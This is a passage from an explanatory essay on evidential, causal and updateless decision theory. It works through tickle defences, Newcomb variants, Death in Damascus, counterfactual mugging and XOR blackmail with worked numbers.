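Of the 600 people who feel drawn to the kitten, 570 pet it and 30 don't. The parasite infects 475 of the 570 and 25 of the 30, which is five-sixths of each group. So an agent who already knows that it feels drawn learns nothing more from petting the kitten about whether it has the parasite. This is what it means for the feeling to *screen off* the act from the infection. For this agent, V is −7.33 for petting and −8.33 for not petting. For people who don't feel drawn, the chance of infection is one-sixth whether or not they pet the kitten, and the values are −0.67 and −1.67. In both cases, petting scores 1 higher than not petting, as it does under U.

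The defence works only if the parasite influences the act through something the agent knows about. If the parasite also weakened people's self-control, infected people who felt drawn to the kitten would give in more often than healthy people who felt equally drawn, and petting would be evidence of infection again.

The philosopher Ellery Eells tried to close this gap with a *metatickle*, a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out his derivation. Let T be the description and C the hidden common cause. Eells assumes that C can influence the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so that:

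P(a|T, C) = P(a|T, not C)

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions. If C makes no difference to the probability of the act once T is known, the act makes no difference to the probability of C:

P(C|T, a) = P(C|T, not a)

The act was evidence about the state only because it was evidence about C. So P(s|T, a) = P(s|T), and V equals U for an agent that knows T.

A critic can reject the assumption that the hidden cause affects only what the agent wants, because it might also change how the agent decides. Eells thought the agent could ignore this possibility, because training and other causes of its rationality would overwhelm any such influence. A critic can also reject the assumption that the agent knows T, because few people can describe all their beliefs and desires. Khan reports that the philosopher Simon Huttegger thought Eells had never adequately explained how an agent gets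 this knowledge.

*Egan and Agents* proposes a repair that doesn't need it. The agent supposes that it has the parasite and sees that petting is better by 1, then supposes that it doesn't and gets the same answer. It then knows that comparing V for the two acts would mislead it in either case, because the comparison treats the better act as a sign of illness. Under the proposal, the agent therefore uses equal probabilities of infection for both acts. This gives the sensible answer, but by using the kind of weights that U uses, and the paper concedes that the argument brings in an aspect of CDT.

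### A predictor that reads inclinations

Eells's followers extend the defence to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scans people, detects perfectly whether each is inclined to take one box or both, and fills the opaque box for those inclined to take one box. Half the people have each inclination, and 99 percent of each group act on it. The predictor then predicts correctly for 99 percent of one-boxers and 99 percent of two-boxers.

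For an agent that doesn't know its own inclination, V has the usual values of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. An agent that knows it was inclined towards one box when the predictor scanned it also knows that the opaque box is full, so V is $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for both. If it knows that it was inclined towards both, the values are $0 and $1,000. V therefore recommends taking both boxes whichever inclination the agent knows it had, and EDT agrees with CDT.

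Neal excludes such cases from Newcomb's problem with a requirement that he labels condition (k). Let B be everything the participant knows, including private facts such as a first inclination to take one box or a dislike of decision theory classes. Condition (k) requires that:

P(prediction correct | one box, B) = P(prediction correct | both boxes, B) = p

The scanner case violates Neal's condition. A participant who knows they are inclined towards one box assigns probability 1 to the prediction being correct if they take one box and 0 if they take both. Neal adds the condition because V should use probabilities that reflect everything the participant knows. The predictor's general record can replace those probabilities only when nothing in B makes the participant's case different.

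Neal's example of a failure is a game show invented by Viger, Hefer and Viger. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 percent of the time, asks a contestant one question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, and Viger and his co-authors seem to be mocking her for it. Neal points out that she could have worked out that the box was empty, because nearly all her fellow students favour taking both boxes and Cassandra would know that. She was therefore in effect choosing between $1,000 and nothing.

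Neal then changes the story so that she has just left a career in military intelligence and has no idea what philosophy students think. If she considers herself a typical student, her own choice is evidence about what the others would choose, and so about Cassandra's forecast. If she thinks her background makes her unusual, condition (k) fails in another way, because Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students and have no ability to predict former intelligence officers. It is harder for her to think she is an exception if the predictor is very accurate, because it is easier to believe that one belongs to an exceptional 10 percent of people than to an exceptional 0.01 percent.

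The condition also fails when participants randomise. Suppose half of them take one box with probability 0.8 and the rest do so with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart but can't foresee the random results. It can be right 80 percent of the time by predicting each group's more likely choice. Someone who has settled on a probability of 0.8 still thinks the prediction has an 80 percent chance of being correct, but also knows that the box is full whichever way the random choice comes out. This case meets a weaker condition that Neal considers, (k'), which requires only that P(prediction correct | B) equal *p*, but the participant's act no longer carries any information about the box.

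The tickle defence and condition (k) apply to different participants, so they are compatible. Whether a real person would meet the condition depends on how the predictor works and how much the person knows about it. Neal thinks some moderately accurate predictors would leave people ignorant enough to meet it, though he argues for taking both boxes even then.

### Conditioning on confounders

The parasite in the kitten example is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the act and the outcome. From a causal decision theorist's point of view, the tickle defence works by conditioning on confounders, or on a variable between a confounder and the act. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, accepts that this handles the smoking lesion, but argues that it can't reproduce all causal reasoning. His counterexamples have no predictor or hidden common cause, and in each the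 best act has no influence on the outcome the agent wants.

Some invented numbers show why conditioning has trouble here. A patient has a 0.9 chance of recovering if the doctor does nothing and a 0.6 chance on either of two drugs. The doctor reasons that doing nothing won't affect the patient's chances, that both drugs would lower them, and that it is best to do nothing. The natural way to put "doing nothing won't affect the chances" in terms of conditional probability is:

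P(recovery | nothing) = P(recovery)

But P(recovery) is an average of the conditional probabilities for the three acts, weighted by how likely the doctor is to choose each. If the three are equally likely, it is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.7. An average is lower than the highest number in it unless all the numbers are the same, so doing nothing appears to raise the chance of recovery from 0.7 to 0.9. Holding a confounder fixed doesn't help, because the probability of recovery given the confounder is also an average over the acts. Replacement avoids this problem because the doctor compares each drug with the patient's natural course, which has a 0.9 chance of ending in recovery however likely the doctor is to interfere.

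V still ranks doing nothing first in this example, so an EDT doctor would make the right choice. Vassend objects that the doctor can't reach that choice by the reasoning that makes it obvious. He expects defenders of EDT to reply that the theory only requires choosing by conditional probabilities and doesn't have to say where they come from. He answers that if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like, the theories no longer differ. His objection is strongest when the agent has no precise probabilities and must reason directly from what influences what. The rules of Newcomb's problem provide precise probabilities, so the objection doesn't bear on the dispute over that problem.

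### Intending one act and doing another

An agent can combine the two methods by conditioning on its own intention and then replacing the act. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with a dishonest casino. Whether a gambler is drunk and whether the machine is blinking together determine which of two slot machines the gambler is drawn to, although the gambler doesn't realise this. The casino has built the machines to sense both and adjust the chance of winning. The four combinations are equally likely, and an asterisk marks the machine gamblers in each would choose if left to themselves.

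| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

An observer on the casino floor sees gamblers win 15 percent of the time on either machine, the average of 0.10 and 0.20. The law requires 30 percent. State inspectors pay randomly chosen gamblers to play a randomly chosen machine, so a gambler's condition doesn't affect which machine they play. The inspectors find a win rate of (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30 on each machine, and the casino passes the inspection.

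In terms of the formulas, P(win|machine) is 0.15 and P(win|do(machine)) is 0.30. Neither figure helps a gambler choose, because each is the same for both machines. But a gambler about to play machine 1 must be either sober in front of a machine that isn't blinking or drunk in front of one that is. In those two conditions machine 2 pays 0.50 and 0.40, an average of 0.45. A gambler about to play machine 2 would likewise win 45 percent of the time by switching to machine 1. Bareinboim and colleagues recommend choosing the act with the highest expected payoff given the intention:

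E(payoff if I did a | I was about to do x)

This is U with the intention included in the history. The gambler treats the intention as evidence about the hidden condition and then changes the act while holding that evidence fixed.

To test the rule, they simulated learning programs over 1,000 rounds and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. A standard program that compared the two machines fell about 150 wins short, on average, of always making the best choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such a program's shortfall keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. A second program, which also recorded its intention (the machine it was drawn to), fell about 11 wins short. A third recorded its intention too, but started with the win rates seen on the casino floor, which show how often following the intention wins. It fell about 1 win short.

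In a second simulation, machine 1 paid more than machine 2 when gamblers chose freely (0.40 against 0.15), but slightly less in the experiment, where chance chose for them (0.35 against 0.375). Neither comparison shows that gamblers do best by always playing the machine they aren't drawn to. This pays 0.60 for those drawn to machine 1 and 0.30 for those drawn to machine 2.

Conditioning on both the intention and the act can also reach 0.45 in the original casino. This requires that the final act give no further information about the hidden condition once the intention is known, as happens when the agent follows a fixed rule such as "always switch" or tosses a coin. An agent that conditions only on the act, using figures from the casino floor, gets 0.15 for both machines. So the gambler's main advantage comes from noticing the intention, which an agent of either kind can do.

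The intention is informative here because the gambler doesn't know what caused it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) suggests that a computer program would not often be in this position. A program's interface defines its possible inputs, which cause its outputs, so those causes are unlikely to be hidden from a learner with access to the program.

### Facts that come after the act

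The gambler can safely keep the intention fixed because it comes before the act, and switching machines doesn't change it. Bareinboim and colleagues warn that not every variable can be kept fixed this way. Variables that depend on the act are the most likely to cause mistakes. An agent that replaces the act has to work them out again, just as imagining Dallas without Oswald's shot meant working out again what happened to Kennedy.

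An agent with a reliable forecast of the outcome may wrongly keep such a fact fixed. Of 100 students like the one deciding whether to study, 20 would pass either way, 70 would pass only if they studied, and 10 would fail either way. Half of each group studies, so 55 students pass: the 20 who would pass either way and the 35 who needed to study and did. A forecaster who knows each student's group and plans writes "pass" beside those 55 names, and has never been wrong about a student who hadn't seen the list. The student then finds the list and reads "pass" beside her name.

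If she holds the pass fixed and replaces studying with resting, she compares a utility of 5 for passing without work with a utility of 1 for passing after work, and decides to rest. But if all 55 students reasoned like this, 35 would fail. Their average utility would be (20 × 5 + 35 × (−2)) / 55, or about 0.55, whereas if they all studied, they would all pass and get 1. The forecast was right about those 35 because they were going to study, so it would be wrong about them if they rested.

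She can use what the forecast reveals about facts that don't depend on her act. The forecast rules out the group that would fail either way and gives her a 20/55 chance of being someone who would pass without studying. U is then 1 for studying and 0.55 for resting, so she should study. Everitt and colleagues' formula for U has this restriction built in, because *h* contains only what happened before the act, which includes the word on the list but not the exam result.

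Conditioning on the forecaster's past record needs care too. Every student marked "pass" who rested did pass, which seems to give V(rest) = 5 and V(study) = 1. But those students hadn't seen the list, and they all belonged to the group that would pass either way. A student who rests because she read the forecast is not typical of that group. If she allows for this, V agrees with U. If she is convinced that the forecaster is right even about students who read the list, V is higher for resting, and the two methods give different answers, much as in Newcomb's problem.

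### Death in Damascus

An agent's probabilities about its own choice are also part of what it knows, and they change as it deliberates. In Newcomb's problem, these changes don't affect the ranking of the acts by U, because taking both boxes stays $1,000 ahead. In other problems, they can change which act has the higher U.

*Egan and Agents* presents the philosopher Andy Egan's example of Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose pressing is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. If *q* is his probability of being a psychopath, U(press) is 10 − 100*q*. When *q* is 0.05, U(press) is 5, so he should press according to U. But leaning towards pressing is evidence that he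 is a psychopath, and once *q* goes above 0.1, U(press) is negative. V includes this evidence from the start, so pressing has a lower V than not pressing.

Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper discussed, has this instability whichever act the agent leans towards. In Khan's version, Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death's appointment book already names the city where he will come for her, and he predicts people's movements with 99 percent accuracy. Survival has a value of 10 and the journey has a value of −1.

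| Tereza's choice | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 0 | 10 |
| Flees | 9 | −1 |

Conditioning steadily recommends staying. V(stay) is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and V(flee) is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 9 = −0.9. Death will almost certainly find her in either city, so she does better to avoid the journey.

To work out U, let *q* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo. Then:

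U(stay) = 10q

U(flee) = 9 × (1 − q) − q = 9 − 10q

The value of *q* depends on how likely Tereza thinks she is to flee. If that probability is *f*, then q = 0.99f + 0.01 × (1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.98f.

| Probability of fleeing, f | Death in Aleppo, q | U(stay) | U(flee) | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 | Flee |
| 0.2 | 0.206 | 2.06 | 6.94 | Flee |
| 0.449 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Neither |
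| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Stay |
| 0.8 | 0.794 | 7.94 | 1.06 | Stay |
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 | Stay |

When she leans strongly towards either option, the other looks better. The two options have equal value when 10q = 9 − 10q, which gives q = 0.45. Solving 0.45 = 0.01 + 0.98f then gives f = 0.44/0.98, or about 0.449. Khan gives 0.474 for the same payoffs and accuracy, but that figure doesn't follow from these equations.

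Skyrms modelled deliberation as gradual movement towards whichever act currently has the higher expected utility, at a speed proportional to the difference. Suppose Tereza's probability of fleeing, *f*, starts at 0.5 and changes at each step by 0.02 times U(flee) − U(stay). It falls to 0.48, then 0.468, then 0.460, and settles at 0.449. If the multiplier were 0.2 instead, *f* would overshoot and swing between 0 and 1.

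Theorists disagree about what she should do when she gets there. In Skyrms's model she can choose only to stay or to flee, so a probability of 0.449 means she is still undecided. Joyce lets her use a chance device that sends her to Aleppo with that probability. If Death can't foresee what the device will do and is in Aleppo with probability 0.45, her expected utility is 4.5. If he predicts where she ends up with 99 percent accuracy even when she uses the device, her expected utility is 0.449 × (−0.9) + 0.551 × 0.1, or about −0.35, which is worse than the 0.1 she can expect from staying.

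Huttegger combined Skyrms's model with Eells's metatickle, so that an agent following EDT learns its own beliefs and desires by deliberating. In Newcomb's problem, this agent ends up taking both boxes, as CDT recommends. Khan shows that the result doesn't carry over to Death in Damascus, where deliberation can end differently depending on how learning about oneself weakens the link between act and state.

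## Dropping the probability of an observation from the calculation

An agent that has observed something normally updates its probabilities and then compares its acts. It doesn't consider how likely the observation was, or what it would have done after a different one. The student whose mock-exam slip says "fail" plans the coming weekend without considering what she would have done after a "pass". This shortcut leaves out part of the value of her policy. The omission is harmless if that part is the same for every option, but it often differs between options when a predictor has examined the policy.

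### When updating leaves the best choice unchanged

Let *o* be an observation and π a policy. Before the agent observes anything, the expected utility of the policy has two parts, one for the cases where the agent goes on to observe *o* and one for all the other cases:

EU(π) = P(o|π) × E[u|o,π] + P(not o|π) × E[u|not o,π]

P(o|π) is the probability that an agent with this policy observes *o*, and E[u|o,π] is its expected utility if it does.

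Take two policies, π₁ and π₂, that prescribe different acts after *o* and the same acts after anything else. Suppose that the choice between them makes no difference to the probability of *o*, so that P(o) is the same for both. Suppose also that it makes no difference to the part for the other cases, and call that part K. Then:

EU(π₁) = P(o) × E[u|o,π₁] + K

EU(π₂) = P(o) × E[u|o,π₂] + K

Subtracting one line from the other removes K:

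EU(π₁) − EU(π₂) = P(o) × (E[u|o,π₁] − E[u|o,π₂])

The bracket is the comparison the agent makes after updating. Multiplying it by a positive P(o) can shrink the difference but can't change its sign, so the act that looks better after the observation also belongs to the better policy. P(o) is a *common factor*, a probability that multiplies the value of every option equally. K is added to the value of every option, so it cancels, much as the million did under U.

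Suppose the student has a 0.4 chance of a "fail" slip. After a "fail", studying is worth 0 to her and resting is worth −1.5. Whatever she does after a "pass" is worth 2. In advance, the policy of studying after a "fail" is then worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the policy of resting is worth 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.6. The gap of 0.6 is 0.4 times the gap of 1.5 between studying and resting once she has read a "fail", so she can ignore both the 0.4 and the value of what happens after a "pass" when she chooses.

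*Updateless evaluation* ranks policies by EU(π), using the probabilities the agent held before any observation. Despite what the name may suggest, the agent still responds to what it sees, but it doesn't update the probabilities it uses to compare policies. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a forum introduction to the best-known theory of this kind, reduces it to maximising unconditional expected utility.

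According to the same introduction, ordinary updating is good enough if a player remembers everything and only chance and the player's own moves decide what happens. The player can then work backwards from the end of the game, updating at each point. This can fail once the game contains what the post calls "telepathic robots", which act on the player's strategy for a situation whether or not the player has met that situation yet. A predictor is a robot of this kind.

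### Two urns and a red ball

One urn holds 90 percent red balls and 10 percent blue, and another holds the reverse. The agent is equally likely to have either in front of it. It draws a red ball and puts it back. It can then stop and get nothing, or draw again from the same urn, gaining 1 if the colours match and losing 2 if they don't.

The table gives the joint probability of each way the two draws can go after a red start.

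| | Red, then red | Red, then blue |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly red urn | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 |
| Mostly blue urn | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| Total | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Multiplying by the payoffs gives 0.41 × 1 + 0.09 × (−2) = 0.23. The agent had a 0.5 chance of starting with a red ball, so the value of drawing again, given that it did, is 0.23 / 0.5 = 0.46. Both numbers are positive, so the agent should draw again. The plan "draw again after red, stop after blue" also has a value of 0.23 before the game starts. By symmetry, drawing again after a blue ball adds another 0.23.

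The agent may therefore skip the division by 0.5, but it must still include the red ball in the joint probabilities. If it treats the second draw as a fresh draw from an unknown urn, red and blue look equally likely, and drawing again seems to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. This calculation uses the red ball to decide which colour wins, but not to work out how likely each urn is. The correct probability of a second red ball is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82.

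Because P(o) cancels, its size makes no difference. Suppose the host reveals the first ball only once in a thousand games, whatever its colour. The joint terms then sum to 0.00023, the chance of seeing a red ball is 0.0005, and the quotient is still 0.46. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, call this property of Bayesian updating *homogeneity* and take it to express complete trust in the stated procedure. An agent who doubts the procedure has reason to react to how rare an observation is. Their example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so improbable that it suggests a scam.

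Suppose the agent in the urn example allows a 1 percent chance that the report comes from a hoaxer, who announces "red" half the time whichever urn is there. If an honest host reveals every first ball, the probability of the mostly red urn after a report of red is 0.896, and another draw is worth about 0.45. If an honest host reveals only one ball in a thousand, most reports of red come from hoaxers, so the probability drops to about 0.54 and another draw is worth about −0.41. The agent still follows Bayes' rule and P(o) still cancels, but the joint probabilities now include the hoax.

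### A divisor that differs between acts

An agent that replaces the act after observing *o* can drop P(o) without trouble, since U divides by the same P(o) for every act. An agent that conditions has to divide by more:

V(a) = Σ P(s, o, a) × u(a,s) / P(o, a)

The divisor P(o, a) is the probability that the agent observes *o* and then does *a*, which equals P(o) × P(a|o). P(o) is the same for every act, but P(a|o) is larger for an act the agent expects to do.

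In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent is 99 percent sure that it will take both boxes and the predictor's accuracy is 0.99. The only thing it has observed is the rules, so P(o) is 1. Without the division, the sums are:

One box: 0.0099 × 1,000,000 = 9,900

Both boxes: 0.0099 × 1,001,000 + 0.9801 × 1,000 = 10,890

Taking both boxes has the higher sum only because the agent expected to take both. Dividing each sum by the probability of its act, 0.01 for one box and 0.99 for both, gives the usual $990,000 and $11,000, so taking one box is better. An EDT agent can drop the divisor only when it thinks all its acts are equally likely.

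### Dynamic consistency

The factoring derivation is one half of a theorem in economics. An agent is *dynamically consistent* when its updated preferences respect the choices it made in advance for each contingency. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) explains that such an agent both carries out its plan and would have been willing to commit beforehand to any option it prefers after the observation.

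Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proved the link between dynamic consistency and Bayes' rule for agents with purely subjective probabilities. Epstein (2005), in *An Axiomatic Model of Non-Bayesian Updating*, puts the result roughly as follows. If an agent maximises expected utility at every point and ignores the parts of the decision tree that did not come about, it is dynamically consistent exactly when it keeps the same utilities throughout and updates by Bayes' rule.

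The derivation above is enough to get from Bayes' rule to consistency. In these models, an option assigns a result to each state, and choosing an option does not change the probabilities of the states. To test consistency, one compares two options whose results differ only if an event happens. The event therefore has the same probability under both options, and the cases where it doesn't happen have the same value.

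Conversely, an agent that breaks Bayes' rule will sometimes abandon its own plans. Suppose an agent sees the red ball but still treats the urns as equally likely. Before the game, it valued drawing again after a red ball at 0.23, so it planned to draw. After seeing the red ball, it values another draw at −0.5 and stops. Bayes' rule prevents such reversals because it multiplies the joint probabilities of all the remaining states by the same number, 1/P(o), which preserves the odds between them. If an agent's odds between two of those states shifted after the observation, somebody could offer it a bet at odds between the old and new ones, and the agent would reverse its plan to accept or refuse the bet.

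Epstein's example is an investor who plans to keep a mix of shares and bonds if bad news arrives. She knows that she will exaggerate the news and be tempted to sell all her shares, so she would pay now to have a manager hold the planned portfolio. Willingness to pay for protection against one's own later choices is the usual sign of dynamic inconsistency. Agents in the problems below are also willing to pay for such protection, even though they follow Bayes' rule without error.

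### Transparent Newcomb

In transparent Newcomb, both boxes are glass. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing the million. Otherwise it leaves the large box empty. The small box holds $1,000 as before. The predictor's accuracy is 0.99. An agent that finds the large box empty takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

| Policy on seeing the million | Chance that the large box is full | Value before looking | Value with the million in view |
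|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.99 | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | 0.01 | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

Before the agent looks, the policy of taking one box has a value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000, and the policy of taking both has a value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000.

An agent that updates on seeing the million compares the figures in the last column and takes both boxes, whether it follows CDT or EDT, as in Newcomb with looking. But P(full) is not a common factor here, since it is 0.99 if the agent's policy is to take one box and 0.01 if its policy is to take both. Dropping it leaves only the $1,000 advantage of taking both boxes and omits the $979,010 advantage in expected payoff of the one-box policy. Taking one box is the better policy even when the predictor is barely better than chance, at any accuracy above about 0.50025.

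With a perfect predictor, an agent whose policy is to take both boxes will never find the large box full. P(full|π) is therefore zero, so calculating E[u|full,π] requires dividing by zero. The theorem on dynamic consistency does not help here because, as *Inertial Updating* (2023) points out, dynamic consistency places no restriction on beliefs after events of probability zero. The paper counts this as a major drawback of the standard model.

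The forum post *CDT=EDT=UDT* suggests a way around this. Its author has since abandoned the post's general direction but not most of its observations. In its version, the large box may hold $1,000 and the small one holds $100, and the predictor perfectly simulates the agent in front of two full boxes. The real agent finds the large box full only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. An agent looking at two full boxes therefore can't be sure that it is the real one.

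Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is simulated, cares only about what the real agent is paid, and expects the real agent to take one box if the large box is full. If it takes one box, the real agent gets $1,000 whether the chooser was real or simulated. If it takes both, the real agent gets $1,100 if the chooser was real and $100 if the chooser was simulated, an average of $600. So taking one box is better even after updating, as it would be for any chance of being simulated above 0.1. This repair depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor relied on a questionnaire or a brain scan, the agent would have no reason to wonder whether it was real.

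### Counterfactual mugging

A policy can also affect the cases in which the agent doesn't make the observation. Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* isolates this effect. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the money.

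The probability of tails is 0.5 whatever the agent's policy, so P(o) really is a common factor. The trouble lies in the addend. With a perfect predictor:

EU(pay) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

EU(refuse) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

The heads term in the expected value is $5,000 under the policy of paying and $0 under the policy of refusing. An agent that has updated on tails drops this term, compares −$100 with $0, and refuses. Conditioning on the act doesn't change this, because the agent already knows the coin landed tails, so paying can't be evidence that it landed heads. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.99 instead, the policy of paying is worth $4,900 and the policy of refusing is worth $50. Paying is the better policy at any accuracy above 0.505.

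Before the toss, an EDT agent would sign a contract to pay, since signing is evidence of a favourable forecast. Whether a CDT agent would sign depends on the timing. If the predictor has yet to study the agent, signing influences the forecast, so the agent signs. If the forecast already exists, replacing the act doesn't change it, so the agent refuses, because signing would only add an even chance of losing $100. The figure of $4,950 therefore depends on an assumption about what the agent is replacing or conditioning on, namely that the forecast varies with the policy.

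Updateless evaluation needs some such assumption in every problem. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* applies the method to the smoking lesion. It treats the lesion as a chance event that no policy can affect and drops the correlation between lesion and choice, so it advises smoking. A commenter who otherwise praised the post thought this reframing "seems like cheating". The complaint has some force, because the advice depends mostly on what the modeller decides the policy can affect, before calculating any expected utility.

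### XOR blackmail

Both parts of the formula can vary with the policy at once, as they do in *XOR blackmail*. (XOR is the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) An agent's house has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and who predicts the agent perfectly, sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these statements is true:

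- The house has termites.
- The agent will pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this truthfully. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter when there are no termites, and one whose policy is to refuse gets it when there are termites.

| Policy on receiving the letter | Chance of a letter | Average cost from cases with a letter | Average cost from cases without one | Total |
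|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 | 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

A policy of paying changes who receives letters and costs an extra $990 on average, but it doesn't prevent termites. One house in a hundred has them under either policy.

Conditioning on both the letter and the act makes paying look much less expensive than refusing. If the agent pays, there must be no termites, and the cost is $1,000. If it refuses, there must be termites, and the cost is $1,000,000. So an EDT agent pays, and it still pays if the blackmailer predicts with an accuracy of 0.99, since the expected costs given the letter are then about $1,100 for paying and $500,000 for refusing.

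A CDT agent refuses to pay because, once it has read the letter, it uses the same probability of termites for both acts, so paying is $1,000 worse. Updateless evaluation also favors refusing, even though the CDT agent has updated on the letter. But in transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging, updating on the observation is enough to make both CDT and EDT agents depart from the better policy. An agent can therefore avoid paying this kind of blackmailer either by not conditioning on its acts or by not updating on the letter, and XOR blackmail alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

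### Whether branches already ruled out should count

Someone who is asked for $100 after tails can answer that the $10,000 was available only after heads, and the coin did not land heads. The economic principle of *consequentialism*, a word with a different meaning in ethics, supports this answer. As Galanis states the principle, an agent's preferences after an observation should not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen.

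Galanis notes that expected utility theory is compatible with both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. In ordinary problems the two don't conflict, which may be why both seem obviously right. Counterfactual mugging forces a choice between them, because an agent that pays lets an outcome of the coin toss that didn't occur affect its decision, while an agent that refuses abandons the policy it would have chosen in advance.

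Defenders of paying can point out that the usual reason for updating doesn't apply here. If people update to keep their choices consistent with their plans, as Hanany and Klibanoff suggest most economists do, they have no such reason to update when doing so makes the two conflict. An agent that never departs from its best policy also doesn't need contracts, managers or other devices to bind itself. This is a challenge for anyone whose only reason for updating is consistency, but not for someone who thinks the certain loss of $100 is reason enough to refuse.

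*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* offers deeper grounds. It describes a view on which there is no objective present moment and no lasting personal identity, an agent is no different in principle from an automaton that functions identically, and every outcome of a random event occurs in some parallel universe. An agent who is asked for $100 then has a counterpart in another universe who receives $10,000, and the predictor's forecast is in effect another instance of the agent's own choice. Paying becomes an ordinary trade between two people whose interests the agent shares. Anyone who accepts these premises will find the objection weak, but the premises are at least as contentious as the conclusion. They also require the agent to care about the counterpart's money as much as its own.

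Critics can add that plans have no special authority over later judgement. Epstein, writing about agents with subjective probabilities, holds that an agent may change its view of the world after a particular signal without being irrational, since no belief was objectively correct in the first place. This supports the critics only in part. Epstein's agent reinterprets what a signal means, whereas the agent in counterfactual mugging still agrees with its earlier self about the coin, the predictor and every conditional probability, but now leaves one outcome of the coin out of its calculation.

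Economists sometimes face the same choice in problems without a predictor. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they prefer to know the odds. Suppose someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. A person who sticks to both plans must choose red if yellow would have paid nothing and black if yellow would have paid the prize, even though yellow is no longer possible. A person who ignores yellow must abandon one of the plans. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* reports that models of such preferences typically violate dynamic consistency. This is evidence about which principle economists find easier to give up, but weaker evidence about which one a rational agent should keep.

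The objection to counting ruled-out branches is stronger in counterfactual mugging than in transparent Newcomb. In transparent Newcomb, nearly everyone whose policy is to take one box sees the million and gets it, so the policy pays off in the branch the agent is in. The updating agent's objection is that this policy gives up another $1,000. Someone who pays in counterfactual mugging knows they will get nothing back in the actual branch. A person could reasonably take one box in transparent Newcomb and still refuse to pay the $100 in counterfactual mugging.

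Agents that update and agents that don't can also accept different problems as fair tests. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an agent that updates can claim fair treatment only in problems where its payoff depends on what it does given the observations it actually makes. An updateless agent can accept a wider class of problems, in which the payoff depends on what it would do given any observation. Counterfactual mugging is unfair by the narrower standard, because people who land heads and get nothing have done nothing wrong and are being punished for conduct in a situation they never faced. It is fair by the wider standard, because the predictor is responding to their bad policy.

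Supporters of updateless evaluation still have to explain which probabilities count as prior ones. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* starts from a reader who would pay and asks where the two probabilities of one half in the calculation came from. They seem to come from the fair coin, but a prior could also give weight to a second kind of predictor, one who pays $10,000 to people who would refuse. If the agent gave both kinds equal weight, the prizes would cancel and only the $100 payment would remain. To set the second kind aside, the agent needs to use the fact that it has met the first, so it has to update on some of what it has seen.

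It is equally unclear how far back the prior should reach. Suppose the coin fell a million years ago, and the predictor would have turned the sky green if it had landed heads. Everyone who has seen the sky has had evidence of the result, so no human could have signed a contract before learning it. The argument that the agent would have wanted to commit in advance therefore does not apply. An updateless agent still pays if its prior leaves out the colour of the sky.

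## Replacing an observation: the unreliable calculator

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees tails can still affect what it would have received after heads. Nesov, who devised that problem, posted another called "Counterfactual Calculation" on 31 January 2011. In the new problem, the agent's decision takes effect only in cases where it would have seen something else, so it must work out how much of what it has learned still applies in those cases.

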